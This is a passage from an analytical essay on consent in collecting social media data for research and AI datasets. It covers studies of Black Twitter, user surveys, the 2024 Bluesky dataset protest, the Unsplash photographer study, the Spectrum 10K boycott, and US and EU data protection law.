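Participants complained most often about stolen content. They described websites such as BuzzFeed building articles out of Black Twitter's jokes, and a white TikTok star becoming famous with a dance that a Black girl had invented. One participant said that white people had been taking credit for Black people's songs, stories and inventions for several hundred years. "Your data" in the reply to the researcher can therefore refer to ownership as well as privacy, and the two call for different remedies. Researchers usually protect privacy by removing names from posts, but this may make the wrong worse for someone who objects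 that others profit from her words without crediting her.

Klassen and colleagues used similar methods themselves to prepare their interview questions. They collected 75,012 tweets through Twitter's API by searching for hashtags such as #BlackTwitter and #BlackLivesMatter, then analysed a random thousand. They don't mention trying to ask the people who wrote the tweets. They had better reasons than most, since two of the five researchers are Black women and the tweets helped them ask informed questions. But an objection to strangers gathering posts without asking would apply to them too.

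Klassen found the 18 participants by tweeting under #BlackTwitter and asking people to pass the invitation on. Seventeen were women, and one was Chinese American. People who want nothing to do with researchers were unlikely to reply, so the interviews may understate hostility to research. The interviews can show what some users object to, but not how many users share each objection.

### Whether a Black researcher settles the matter

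An earlier dispute at the University of Southern California (USC) concerned the researchers' identity. A USC laboratory's web page about its study of Black Twitter showed pictures of three white men. According to Model View Culture's *Social Media and Academic Surveillance*, the project looked like privileged white academics using Black people's posts without consent, discussion or payment. After the public reaction, Dayna Chatman, a Black graduate student, said she had led the study. The page had not originally shown her name, and she said she had not approved its description of the project.

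*The Twitter Facts of Life*, a post on the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom's blog, defends the first reaction as reasonable because white people have usually been the ones "doing the science on us". But it argues that people who had objected to white researchers should have revised their complaint once they learned about Chatman, and that some carried on as if that did not matter.

This is a fair reply to people who objected only to the researchers' race, but it does not answer the complaint about consent. Model View Culture noted that, even after Chatman spoke, the project had published nothing about the ethics of collecting individual users' posts. A Black researcher may understand the posts better and may have to face the community afterwards, but the people who wrote the posts have still not agreed to their collection.

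Christina Chance, the 2025 paper's first author, describes herself as both a researcher and a participant in Black Twitter. She asks whether Black researchers have the right to study it, and finds no straightforward answer. She and Chang also warn that one researcher who belongs to a community cannot represent everyone in it. People also disagree about who belongs to Black Twitter. Of the 18 people Klassen interviewed in 2020, six considered anyone who was not Black an outsider, while two Black interviewees considered themselves outsiders because they took little part in it.

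Users may care so much about a researcher's identity partly because they know little else about the project. If a team does not explain its purpose or ask for permission, its members' faces on a web page are some of the only evidence of its intentions. People would have had more to judge if the page had named Chatman and described her methods from the start.

### What Twitter users thought the rules were

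Fiesler and another colleague had already surveyed Twitter users in July 2016. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1.50 each and analysed the answers of 268 people who mostly used public accounts. The results, published in 2018, are now mainly of historical interest, because people answered long before chatbots trained on web text made scraping a public controversy.

Sixty-one per cent of respondents had not known that researchers sometimes used tweets. Forty-three per cent believed researchers needed the user's permission to use a tweet. Most of this group thought research ethics required it, while others pointed to Twitter's terms or to copyright law. Those who relied on Twitter's terms were wrong, since its privacy policy listed universities among the organisations that received public posts. Many US ethics boards also consider studies of public posts outside their responsibility.

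These mistakes weaken the argument from implied consent. A researcher who treats a public post as agreement assumes the person who posted it understood what she was accepting. If she thought researchers had to ask her first, her post is not evidence that she would accept research without permission. A post is a stronger sign of agreement if the person knew the rules.

If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53 per cent of respondents would say yes, 14 per cent would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. Yet 65 per cent thought researchers should not use tweets without permission, and 80 per cent would want to know if a researcher used one of theirs. Many people evidently want to be asked even when they expect to agree. Twenty-one per cent would feel uncomfortable if researchers analysed their tweet along with millions of others, compared with 47 per cent if it were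 one of a few dozen. Very large datasets may therefore trouble people less, but 67 per cent would be uncomfortable with a study if researchers never told them about it, and 64 per cent if they had deleted the tweet.

### Testing consent against other concerns

People asked directly whether consent matters may say yes because that seems the proper answer. Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak (2023), in *When research is the context*, used factorial vignettes to reduce this problem. Each respondent read 35 short descriptions of someone using their social media data. Software randomly varied who collected the data, what content they took, why they wanted it, and what they told the user. One description might have psychologists collecting family photographs from Instagram to predict drug use without telling the person who posted them.

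After each description, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how concerning and how appropriate it was. Because the details varied separately, the researchers could estimate how much each one contributed to the rating, even if respondents could not have explained their own reasons. In September 2020 they surveyed 407 users of dating apps, 402 of Instagram and 403 of Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. These are the average ratings that Gilbert and colleagues report for how appropriate the research was:

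| What researchers do | Dating apps | Instagram | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for consent before the study | 69.5 | 60.0 | 62.2 |
| Tell users about the study afterwards | 67.2 | 57.1 | 55.1 |
| Share the results with the public | 68.3 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| Never tell users | 66.0 | 55.2 | 51.2 |

Users rated research with prior consent highest on every platform, and undisclosed research lowest. Research disclosed afterwards fell in between, so late notice still has some value to users when teams cannot reach them before collecting their data. An earlier survey of Facebook users by the same three researchers also found that prior consent made people more comfortable.

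Gilbert and colleagues conclude that consent had the greatest impact of any factor across the three platforms, but their averages suggest that its effect varied and that the purpose of the research could matter more. Average ratings were 11 points higher on Reddit when researchers asked people first than when they never told them, but less than five points higher on Instagram and dating apps. Instagram users gave an average of 60.9 to research for combating online harassment and 50.2 to research for predicting people's sexuality, a gap more than twice as large as the one between asking and never telling there. Consent raised ratings on every platform, but it probably would not have led people to accept a purpose they disliked.

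Of nine kinds of data collector, including academics, advertisers and technology companies, law enforcement received the lowest average rating for appropriateness on all three platforms. Klassen's participants worried about the police for reasons connected with race, but unease about police use of social media is evidently wider than that.

White people made up 80 per cent of the dating-app users, 74 per cent of the Instagram users and 69 per cent of the Reddit users. Black people made up between 8.5 and 11.7 per cent of each group, 123 people in all, and the article gives no separate results for them. All respondents lived in the United States. The surveys are therefore good evidence that Americans in general prefer researchers to ask, but they provide very little evidence about whether Black Americans' views differ.

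Averages can also hide the views of the people who would bear the risk. The dating-app users gave the prediction of sexuality an average rating of 65.6, only a few points below the more popular purposes, but about three-quarters of them were heterosexual. Gay and bisexual people have more to fear from such a prediction and may have rated it lower. The model trained on faces from dating profiles was built for this purpose, and an average across all users cannot show how acceptable it would be to the people it was meant to identify.

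### Sixty people from Black and Latin American communities

For *An Investigation into Black and Brown Communities' Engagement with Data & Technology*, Al-Haque, Thompson and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people how they shared their data and how comfortable they were with researchers and companies using it. Of the respondents, 38 were Black and nine were Latin American. Most of the others were South Asian or of mixed Black or Latin American heritage.

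Thirty-six of the 60 respondents were comfortable with or indifferent to researchers using their data with consent. Without consent, 46 were uncomfortable. Respondents were less comfortable with companies in both cases. Fifty-one were uncomfortable with a company using their data without consent, and 31 were uncomfortable even with consent.

Consent made research acceptable to most of these people, but for about half of them it was not enough to make them comfortable with research by a company. Someone might agree to Google's face scans after a full and honest explanation and still dislike the arrangement. Others might refuse, and a company that recruits only people who agree would never learn why. The result also matters for university researchers, because companies can use datasets that universities release publicly, and a volunteer who was happy to help a university may not be happy about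 that.

Al-Haque and colleagues write that their finding contradicts the earlier Facebook survey, which they read as showing that users were more wary of research than of other uses. The two findings probably conflict less than that, because the participants were making different comparisons. People in the Facebook survey compared research with uses such as improving the platform, which many would expect as part of the service, while Al-Haque's respondents compared researchers with companies in general. A person can accept that Facebook uses her posts to combat harassment, agree to a university study if asked, and still not want other companies to have her posts.

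Even with consent, 51 respondents said they would be more comfortable if researchers were open about how they collected and analysed the data and what came of it, and 45 said the same about trusting the organisation. Without consent, only about a third said that knowing or trusting the organisation would make them more comfortable, so for most, a good reputation did not make up for not being asked.

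Several respondents wanted to stay informed after agreeing. One suggested a "warning label" summarising the risks, and another wanted a quick check-up on her data with a way to "unsubscribe" people from it. Others wanted to know where to find the results, or how researchers' use of the data would affect people like them. A single consent form, however careful, would not meet these requests. The Havasupai donors, who heard nothing about the later studies, had a similar complaint. One respondent disliked the whole system of gathering information but called it a "necessary evil", because good data could help vulnerable groups get funding.

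The researchers recruited through a community organisation that works with local Black and Brown populations to promote "data equity". Of the 60 respondents, 31 took part through a community event, where the team had set out iPads for the survey, and 29 came through the organisation's contacts. This was a sensible way to reach people who ignore online advertisements, but it probably also drew people who already thought about data more than most. Fifty-one respondents said they read consent forms before contributing data, which would be a surprisingly high share.

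The respondents were between 18 and 44, and most were women. The team treats the findings as preliminary and plans a larger survey. The results show that a strong preference for consent is not limited to the mostly white groups in earlier surveys. But without white respondents for comparison, they cannot show that Black and Latin American people care more about consent than others do.

### Distrust of medical research

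Researchers have compared the views of Black and white Americans more directly in medicine. In *Distrust, Race and Research*, Corbie-Smith, Thomas and St. George (2002) analysed a national telephone survey about clinical research, with 527 African American and 382 white respondents. On a seven-question index of distrust, African American respondents scored 3.1 on average and white respondents scored 1.8. After adjusting for social and economic differences, the researchers still found that the odds of a high score were 4.7 times as great for African American respondents as for white respondents.

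The interviews took place in 1997. According to California Healthline's *Many Patients Wary of Participating in Medical Research, Study Finds*, almost 80 per cent of African American respondents and 52 per cent of white respondents believed that someone could use them as "guinea pigs" without their consent. About 42 per cent of African Americans and 23 per cent of white people did not trust their doctors to explain fully what taking part in research would involve. Giselle Corbie-Smith told ScienceBlog that both groups were generally distrustful, but that Black people were significantly more likely to be highly distrustful. Given abuses such as the Tuskegee study, this distrust does not seem to be a misunderstanding that better publicity could correct.

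*Different Types of Distrust in Clinical Research among Whites and African Americans*, a later survey of 776 older people, separated distrust between individuals from distrust of society. Twenty-one per cent of African Americans had high distrust of society, compared with 7 per cent of whites, but the two groups gave similar answers to the questions about distrust between individuals. This partly conflicts with the 1997 figures about doctors, and the difference in age between the samples may explain some of the conflict.

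If the later result is right, a researcher people know personally may overcome distrust that a university's name cannot. This fits the advice from Klassen and Fiesler's participants to get to know the community first, and research cited by Al-Haque and colleagues in which Indigenous participants wanted researchers to earn their trust individually. But personal trust alone does not protect people, as the Havasupai case shows.

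Patients who distrust a clinical trial can stay out of it, so the researchers have to win them over or run the trial without them. Web scraping doesn't require people's trust, and those who distrust a dataset's makers may already have their data in it. Their distrust doesn't affect the team unless it becomes public anger.

### How far the evidence reaches AI datasets

People's wish to be asked before researchers use their data is well documented. Twitter users expressed it in 2016, users of three other kinds of platform in 2020, and a mainly Black and Latin American group of respondents in 2025, although the researchers recruited these groups differently and asked them different questions. All the respondents had agreed to take part in a study, so the findings leave out people who avoid research, who would probably care at least as much about consent.

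How people would act on these views is less certain, because respondents judged hypothetical cases and it is easy to say in a survey that one cares about consent. Some people seem to have stopped expecting a choice, which researchers should not treat as consent. One of Al-Haque's respondents assumed, after many online scams, that using the internet always put her data at risk. Lenhart and Shilton (2025), in *I Feel Like All of This Is Already Happening Anyways*, studied young adults' views on giving researchers access to TikTok data, and the title suggests a similar resignation.

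There is much less evidence on whether marginalised groups feel targeted by AI datasets. Klassen's participants in 2020 described people watching and collecting from their community, but the closest they came to describing a dataset maker was the researcher with the #BlackInTheIvory tweets. They worried about police surveillance of activists, and their complaints about theft concerned websites and performers. The surveys covered research and companies in general. Gilbert and colleagues came closer by describing technology companies and predictions about users, but they did not vary whether the collector had chosen people because of their race.

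A dataset of Black Twitter may well anger people more than a general collection that happens to contain it. A general scrape of the web includes Black users' posts among billions of others, while someone who collects tweets by a Black hashtag selects people because of the group they identify with, much as Ricanek's team selected people because they were transgender. The 2016 respondents were less bothered by research on millions of tweets than on a few dozen, which suggests that being picked out is part of what troubles people. But the expectation of more anger is inferred from people's views on the size of a study, and testing it would require describing both kinds of dataset to Black users and comparing their reactions.

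The community has changed since Klassen's interviews. Chance and Chang describe a recent rise in racist content on the platform and a mass departure from Black Twitter. People who left may feel more strongly about researchers using their old posts, or may no longer care. The posts they did not delete remain in collections that other people made while the community was thriving.

### A checklist for studying Black Twitter

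Chance and Chang, who work at the University of California, Los Angeles, propose a checklist for researchers who study Black Twitter or other marginalised communities online. They argue that AI researchers have often treated such communities merely as sources of data. The checklist has seven items:

1. Rely on established social science when grouping people, and don't settle disagreements among people who label data simply by majority vote.
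2. Don't infer a user's race or other characteristics from emoji, location or dialect unless the user has stated them.
3. Remove handles, locations, dates and other identifying details.
4. Release the data only to people who request it and explain what they want it for.
5. When studying closed groups, such as private Facebook groups, give the group's leaders control over the data, drawing on ideas from Indigenous data sovereignty.
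6. Combine statistics with interviews or surveys of the community.
7. Examine how one's own background affects the research, and publish a statement about it.

The researchers recognise that many teams lack the money or institutional support to do all this, so they treat items 1, 2, 3 and 7 as the minimum, which a team could meet without speaking to anyone in the community it studies.

No item requires researchers to ask for consent to use public posts or to notify the people whose posts they collect. Chance and Chang point out that people who post publicly under Twitter's rules have not agreed to see their tweets on a research poster, where outsiders will read them without context. Their remedy is to remove identifying details and control access, which limits the harm but does not give users a say in whether their posts are collected.

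Their own study shows why a researcher might hesitate to require consent. On four days in 2024, they collected 2,780 tweets containing the n-word, a racist slur that many Black people have reclaimed as a friendly term among themselves. They ran the 1,695 tweets that remained after cleaning through Detoxify, a program that scores how abusive a text is. When they changed only one letter of the word to an asterisk, the score for attacks on someone's identity fell by an average of 30.7 per cent. The score therefore depended heavily on the word itself, whatever the writer meant by it.

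Black users who complain that platforms remove their posts unfairly could benefit from this finding. If the team had needed permission from everyone whose tweets it collected, it would have lost many tweets, probably including those of the people most hostile to Black users, which were useful for comparison. The description of how the tweets were collected mentions no contact with the people who wrote them. A public announcement under a Black Twitter hashtag, with an address for people who wanted their tweets removed, would have taken little effort and left most of the data intact, but the checklist does not call for one.

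Some of its items are also hard to apply together. Under item 2, researchers should avoid guessing who is Black from how someone writes, yet Chance and Chang suggest that users who replace the vowel in the n-word are more likely to belong to the community. They need a guess like this to interpret their results, because Twitter does not record who belongs to Black Twitter. Item 3 protects people from harassment by removing their names, but some of Klassen's participants wanted credit for what they wrote. Researchers could ask people which they prefer, if they were in touch with them. Item 4 relies on the kind of check that failed with IBM's dataset.

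The checklist is clearest about who should decide for closed groups with recognised leaders. Black Twitter is open and has no recognised leaders, so item 5 does not apply to it, although the checklist was written mainly for that community. Chance and Chang suggest working with nonprofit organisations and inviting community representatives to research meetings. The representatives could warn a team about uses that would anger people, but they might not agree with each other or with anyone else.

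Chance and Chang surveyed 12 Black social media users aged 22 to 27. Ten said outsiders should never use the n-word, and five did not use it themselves. Respondents disagreed about whether the reclaimed word belonged to African Americans or to Black people everywhere. If twelve people of similar age differ over one word, a much larger community will differ over research on its posts. The checklist has no rule for a project that some members of the community want and others reject.

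## What Bluesky and Unsplash users did when they learned of a dataset

Survey respondents only imagined a study of their posts, but users of Bluesky and Unsplash reacted to real datasets. In 2024, users of Bluesky, a social network much like Twitter, protested a dataset of their posts, and it came down within a day. Economists found that photographers on Unsplash, a site where they give their pictures away, uploaded far fewer pictures after the site released a dataset that included their work.

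### A million Bluesky posts

Bluesky puts everything its users post into a live public feed, called the firehose, which any programmer can read. According to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024), Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, published a million posts from this feed on November 26, 2024. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and he intended the posts for research. He left in their authors' account identifiers, and Candid.Technology's *One million Bluesky public posts released on Hugging Face* reports that a search tool let people look up users by identifier. Users could have checked whether they were in the dataset this way, but the tool also made it just as easy for strangers to look them up.

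Van Strien announced the dataset on Bluesky, which few makers of scraped datasets would do. 404 Media reported on it that evening, and hundreds of users replied in anger. He took the dataset down within about twelve hours of announcing it and apologised for having "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". It held one million posts. Someone else soon collected 298 million Bluesky posts, so many of the people who complained probably had nothing in van Strien's dataset.

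Most of them objected that nobody had asked their permission. Some added that they did not want their writing or art to train AI under any terms, and one pointed out that many artists had joined Bluesky to get away from scraping. In *Discussion about dataset removal*, on the dataset's page, the user tobiasdrundridge set aside law and copyright and objected to being "treated like a resource". Couldry and Mejias make a similar complaint about companies.

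Defenders in the same thread replied that people had chosen to publish these posts, and that open datasets let small research teams do what companies already do in private. They also cited Bluesky's terms, which let the company distribute users' posts. Critics answered that the terms gave this permission to Bluesky, not to Hugging Face. The case for implied consent is stronger here than for Ricanek's YouTube videos, because Bluesky built its network so that outsiders could copy from it. But users had reason to misunderstand, because Bluesky had told artists that it did not train generative AI on their work and had no intention of doing so. This covered only the company's own conduct, but a user could easily have thought it applied to outsiders too.

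*I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024) had already released a much larger academic dataset, with about 235 million posts from more than four million accounts, roughly 81 per cent of all users at the time. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* notes that the researchers had anonymised the posts and explained how people could ask to be left out, and it mentions no protest against the dataset. Users may have found these safeguards acceptable, or most may never have heard of the paper.

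### The copies that followed

Within 24 hours of the first dataset's release, others began posting their own, some to annoy the people who had complained. One developer released two million posts and said the goal was "to have fun". Collections of eight million, 20 million and 298 million posts followed, and 404 Media counted at least six more. The compiler of the largest one answered an imaginary objector with "Then don't post." Another collection consisted of posts discussing van Strien's dataset, so it probably included some of the complaints.

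In the discussion *Opt-out form?*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked the owner of the two-million-post dataset to let people remove themselves. The owner agreed to consider pull requests (edits proposed to someone else's files) from users who proved the posts were theirs, but would not "spend all day manually removing every offended user". One critic pointed out that most people don't know how to send a pull request. Another filed a takedown notice under US copyright law for their own posts.

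That dataset also included people who had turned on a Bluesky setting that asks apps to hide their posts from anyone not logged in. The setting came with a warning that other apps might not respect it, so the owner had not bypassed any barrier. Still, it is hard to infer consent from these users, who had asked for a smaller audience.

The protest worked on van Strien because he cared what users thought, and because senior colleagues at Hugging Face also called the upload a mistake. It had much less effect on strangers who enjoyed the anger. As the host, Hugging Face could have removed their datasets, and one French user told Delangue that the law required it to. *A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez et al., 2025) has since set out steps for hosts to follow when deciding on removal requests, and a process for people or whole communities to make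 them.

Bluesky briefly suspended the developer of the two-million-post dataset, then restored the account. The company also said it wanted to give users a way to signal whether they consented. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* quotes the company comparing this signal to robots.txt, a file in which website owners ask programs not to copy their pages. The company conceded that robots.txt does not always work.

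### Threats against the researcher

Yan, who works in machine learning, reports in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* that van Strien received death threats and that some users added many of his colleagues to lists for blocking AI accounts. Yan began compiling a list of abusive accounts and then received hostile comments, even under a Thanksgiving message. Several other AI researchers said they had become reluctant to use Bluesky.

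The abuse harmed van Strien and gave other researchers a reason to keep quiet about their datasets. He was abused after telling users about his, while people who collect from the same feed without announcing it face no anger. One defender of the dataset complained that critics seemed to want such collection to happen in private. That is unfair to critics who wanted researchers to ask first, but the threats could lead researchers to collect data without telling users.

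Later academic work on Bluesky has protected users' identities without asking for their consent. *A Blue Start* (2025), a dataset of who follows whom, omits account identifiers and gives dates instead of exact times. Ethics boards at Northeastern University and the University of Virginia waived informed consent. The paper argues that seeking consent from every user might threaten privacy more than collecting public data did. This is plausible, since the researchers would have had to contact millions of people and keep track of their answers. A public announcement with a way to opt out would have carried much less of that risk.

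### Whether marginalised users objected as such

Yan looked at the profiles of people who had criticised van Strien's dataset and found two groups that stood out. One was artists, writers and musicians, several of whom said in their profiles that they opposed AI. The other posted adult material, and Yan suggests that they may have worried about no longer being able to delete it. Some people in these groups described themselves as transgender, gay or autistic. The two groups made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the critics, and most of the rest had profiles about everyday life.

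The objections Yan quotes are about consent and AI training. None of the quoted users said the dataset singled out transgender or autistic people, and it did not, since van Strien took posts from the general feed. A transgender user may have had extra reasons to fear a searchable copy of her posts, but a line in someone's profile does not show why they complained. The Bluesky case is therefore good evidence that people were angry about collection without consent, but not that a marginalised group felt targeted.

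### What photographers on Unsplash did

In August 2020 Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 of its images for training AI, including commercial systems. Contributors could not opt out. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024, later revised), Christian Peukert and four other economists compared 8,298 contributors whose pictures were in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures were eligible but left out.

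The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, so the economists used the photographers left out of the dataset to estimate what the others would have done without it. Suppose both groups uploaded ten pictures a month before the release, and afterwards those left out uploaded eight and those included uploaded five. The fall from ten to eight would probably have happened anyway, so the effect of the dataset is the drop from eight to five, or 37.5 per cent.

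The real drop in uploads was about 37 per cent in the revised paper, and a newer summary from the Spanish university Esade, *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, gives a figure of around 40. Few people left the site: contributors in the dataset were about 0.8 percentage points less likely to remain, or about 66 of the 8,298 accounts. The pictures already in the dataset were, if anything, slightly more likely than others to stay online. Deleting them would not have recalled the copies, but photographers could still choose whether to upload new pictures.

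The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed for just one of the groups. Their similar behaviour beforehand makes this more believable, but Unsplash did not choose the images at random. Some photographers who were left out of the dataset may also have heard about it and uploaded less. If so, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

The economists infer that the photographers knew about the dataset because those with more pictures in it cut back their uploads more, and because the drop grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. Nobody asked the photographers whether they knew or why they uploaded less. Some may have learned about the dataset only when the image generators appeared, and others may have known for two years before they saw what such data could produce.

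Money seems to have mattered too. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars the use of its images for AI training. The economists found no significant change in the photographers' Instagram posts, so the photographers had not simply moved their uploads there. Many were probably protecting the value of their work, a different motive from discomfort at being "treated like a resource".

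The economists also estimate that, over three years, the dataset's release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by around 4 per cent and increased repetition by 2.5 per cent. Anyone who later trained a system on Unsplash's pictures would have had less varied data. These effects are small, but the average contributor had at most about three pictures in the dataset. They also give dataset researchers a practical reason to care whether contributors object.

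### Why the photographers had something to withhold

Unsplash needs new pictures, so its contributors could respond by withholding theirs, but the people who appear in the photographs can't do that. A wedding guest who finds her face in a dataset has no account to close and can't stop the photographer from uploading. The 38 people in Ricanek's dataset could have stopped posting videos, but his team already had the ones it wanted. Bluesky users also had little to withhold from van Strien, who already had the posts, so they depended on his willingness to listen.

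Fan fiction writers could also use copyright to respond. In April 2025 a Hugging Face user uploaded about 12.6 million stories from Archive of Our Own, a non-profit fan fiction site. nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* shows that Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset after a takedown notice. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* reports that the uploader contested the removal, and that many writers locked their stories so that only logged-in members could read them. This blocked readers without accounts as well as scrapers.

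Some people also lose more than others by leaving. An Unsplash photographer who uploads less may lose some publicity, while someone who relies on Black Twitter or on other transgender people's videos for advice would lose much more. People from marginalised groups may therefore stay and keep posting even if they object strongly. Neither case shows whether this happens, because Peukert and colleagues did not sample photographers by social group, and Yan looked only at people who had already complained.

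### An autistic boycott

Autistic people in Britain have organised against Spectrum 10K, a genetic study that did not involve an AI dataset. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Autism Research Centre launched it on August 24, 2021. According to Scientific American, they wanted DNA samples and health information from 10,000 autistic people and their families, partly to understand why conditions such as epilepsy often accompany autism.

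Within two weeks opponents had set up a boycott page and a petition. The Transmitter's *Backlash from autistic community pauses research exposes communication gaps* reports that their main concern was that participants had to agree to have their genetic data shared. They also objected that the researchers had not meaningfully consulted autistic people. Unlike the users of Bluesky and Unsplash, most of them heard about the project before it had collected anything from them, and the researchers needed their cooperation to get their DNA.

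The team paused the study that September but, as Autistic Ltd's *Spectrum 10K the boycott continues* (2022) complained, the pause did not oblige it to stop processing the data it had already collected. According to the Health Research Authority's *Spectrum 10K how HRA manages your feedback*, the ethics committee supported further consultation and asked the researchers to work with representatives of the autism community. More than 500 autistic people, parents and carers took part in the consultation.

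The team closed the Spectrum 10K study in January 2025. Autistic Ltd's *Closing Spectrum 10K a victory for autistic advocacy* (2025), by a campaigner who had started a hashtag against the study, credits the protest. The Autism Research Centre's *Spectrum 10K* page gives more weight to advances in autism science since the original grant application, and also mentions computer problems at the university. The protest clearly delayed the study, and without that delay the team might have collected its samples before those advances made them less necessary.

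According to the National Autistic Society's *Spectrum 10K (updated 31.01.25)* (2025), the researchers also explained the closure by saying they no longer needed new DNA because they could use existing health and genetic databases. The closure therefore does not settle the matter. The boycott let autistic people refuse to give new samples, but it gave no say to people whose DNA was already in those databases. Their position depends on what they agreed to when they gave it.

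## When the law lets researchers collect data without telling people

Bluesky users could object to van Strien's dataset because he told them about it. Many researchers have no legal duty to tell people, depending on where they work and what they collect. To compare the rules, suppose a university team copies 100,000 public posts from an open internet forum, written by about 8,000 people who all mention having schizophrenia. The team keeps the usernames so it can follow each person's posts over several years, and it trains software to look for early signs of the illness in people's writing. The team does not contact any of the writers. Many of the 8,000 could lose a job or a relationship if someone linked their username to their name.

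### United States: posts without human subjects

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply it to the rest of their research, but a company that funds its own research usually doesn't have to follow it.

An ethics board first has to decide whether a project involves a "human subject". The Common Rule defines this as a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses or generates "identifiable private information". Copying posts from a forum that anyone can read involves no interaction with the people who wrote them. The posts may well be identifiable, since a username often leads to a name. But information is private only if it concerns behaviour that a person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably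 expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. Posts on a public forum meet neither condition, so the project has no human subjects, and the team does not have to ask for consent, tell anyone or go through a full ethics review.

The test is whether the writer could expect people to see her post, not whether she could expect researchers to use it. A woman who describes her hallucinations on an open forum knows that strangers may read about them. It makes no legal difference if she is surprised that a laboratory has stored six years of her writing and trained software on it.

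The definition also gives researchers a reason to avoid contacting the people they study. If the team wrote to the 8,000 people, asked how they felt about the study and recorded the answers, it would be interacting with them, and the board would have to consider the project. Boards can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and researchers give people relevant information afterwards where appropriate. A team that never contacts anyone doesn't need a waiver, so the requirement to inform people afterwards doesn't apply to it.

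Universities can set stricter policies, and Ricanek's did on paper. The Illinois law behind the lawsuits over Flickr photographs protects scans of faces but not written posts. In *Ethical Conundrums*, an Australian study of research with hacked data, Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) note that researchers in Australia, Britain and the EU, unlike many in the United States and Canada, have to show how they will protect personal information, which can mean applying to an ethics board.

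### European Union: a duty to inform, with an exception for research

The GDPR protects information about an identifiable person even if it is public. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a guide for AI researchers who use social media data, explains that almost everything a team does with posts counts as processing, including collecting, cleaning, training on and publishing them. The forum team would therefore have legal duties to the 8,000 people as soon as it copied their posts.

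Researchers do not necessarily need people's consent to collect their data, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data. According to Oh and colleagues, public universities with a research mandate can usually rely on the public interest. Private organisations more often rely on their "legitimate interests", and have to document why these outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

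The posts also reveal people's health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data on health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. Oh and colleagues report that, under recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, Article 9 covers data from which such a fact could be inferred, even if the inference is wrong. Ricanek's videos, in which people discussed hormone treatment, would fall under Article 9, and a collection of tweets chosen to represent Black users probably would too.

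One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", which resembles implied consent. It covers a woman who writes about her schizophrenia under her own name, but if she mentions that her brother also has the illness, it does not cover that information about him. It is less clear whether it covers someone who posts as BlueHeron42, since readers know only the username. Another exception allows research under EU or national law if the researchers have suitable safeguards for people's rights. This is a safer basis for the forum project, but its terms vary between countries.

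Article 14 of the GDPR separately requires an organisation that gets someone's data from another source to tell them its identity, why it wants the data, where the data came from and what rights they have, usually within a month. Researchers can skip this if informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the research. The GDPR's preamble lists the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards as factors to consider. Researchers who use this exception must still take measures to protect people, "including making the information publicly available", so they can replace individual notice with public notice but cannot keep the collection secret.

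The forum team probably could not use this exception. If the forum has private messages, a program that copied posts from 8,000 accounts could probably message those accounts too. The team would have a better argument if many accounts were long abandoned or the forum blocked bulk messages. A team with posts from four million Bluesky users could justify using the exception much more easily.

Article 89 requires safeguards for research, such as collecting no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes where the research allows it. Oh and colleagues write that a researcher can't copy a whole section of a discussion site just in case some of it proves useful. Codes protect people who write posts less than people who give blood samples, because anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find who wrote it. Researchers must also write an assessment of the risks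 before they start. People can ask researchers to delete their data, but the researchers may refuse if deletion would seriously impair the study.

A website's terms may protect users less than they expect. EU copyright law lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access to analyse it with software, even if the site's terms forbid this. Companies do not have this right if the site has reserved its rights. Someone who chose a forum because it banned scraping could not rely on that ban to stop a university from copying their posts.

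The GDPR covers organisations outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. This is narrower than Oh and colleagues suggest when they write that it applies to data about people in the EU wherever the researchers work. Following people's writing for years looks like monitoring, so an American team might have to inform the Germans on a forum but not the Americans who replied to them. European regulators would struggle to enforce this against a university with no presence in the EU.

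### Proposals to change the EU rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed several changes to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws. None of these changes is in force.

The GDPR gives researchers special treatment but has no binding definition of scientific research. The Commission would define it as work that adds to knowledge or applies existing knowledge in new ways, aims to benefit society and follows the field's ethical standards, even if it also serves a commercial interest. The university's forum project would qualify. A company that built the same software to sell to insurers might also try to qualify, and if it succeeded, it could use the research exception to the notice requirement.

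In *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, Wyber (2026) describes the European Parliament's divisions over how to define scientific research. Its two lead negotiators on the proposal published a joint draft in June 2026 that kept most of the Commission's definition, then proposed opposing versions. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, would follow the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand, from the centre-left, would limit the definition to independent research in the public interest. Some other members want to state explicitly that developing AI can be research, while others want to state that it can't. Wyber, who writes on behalf of researchers, universities and libraries, argues that a clear definition is better than leaving courts to decide case by case. A clear definition is better for researchers, but a broad one would give companies certainty and leave the people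 in their datasets worse off.

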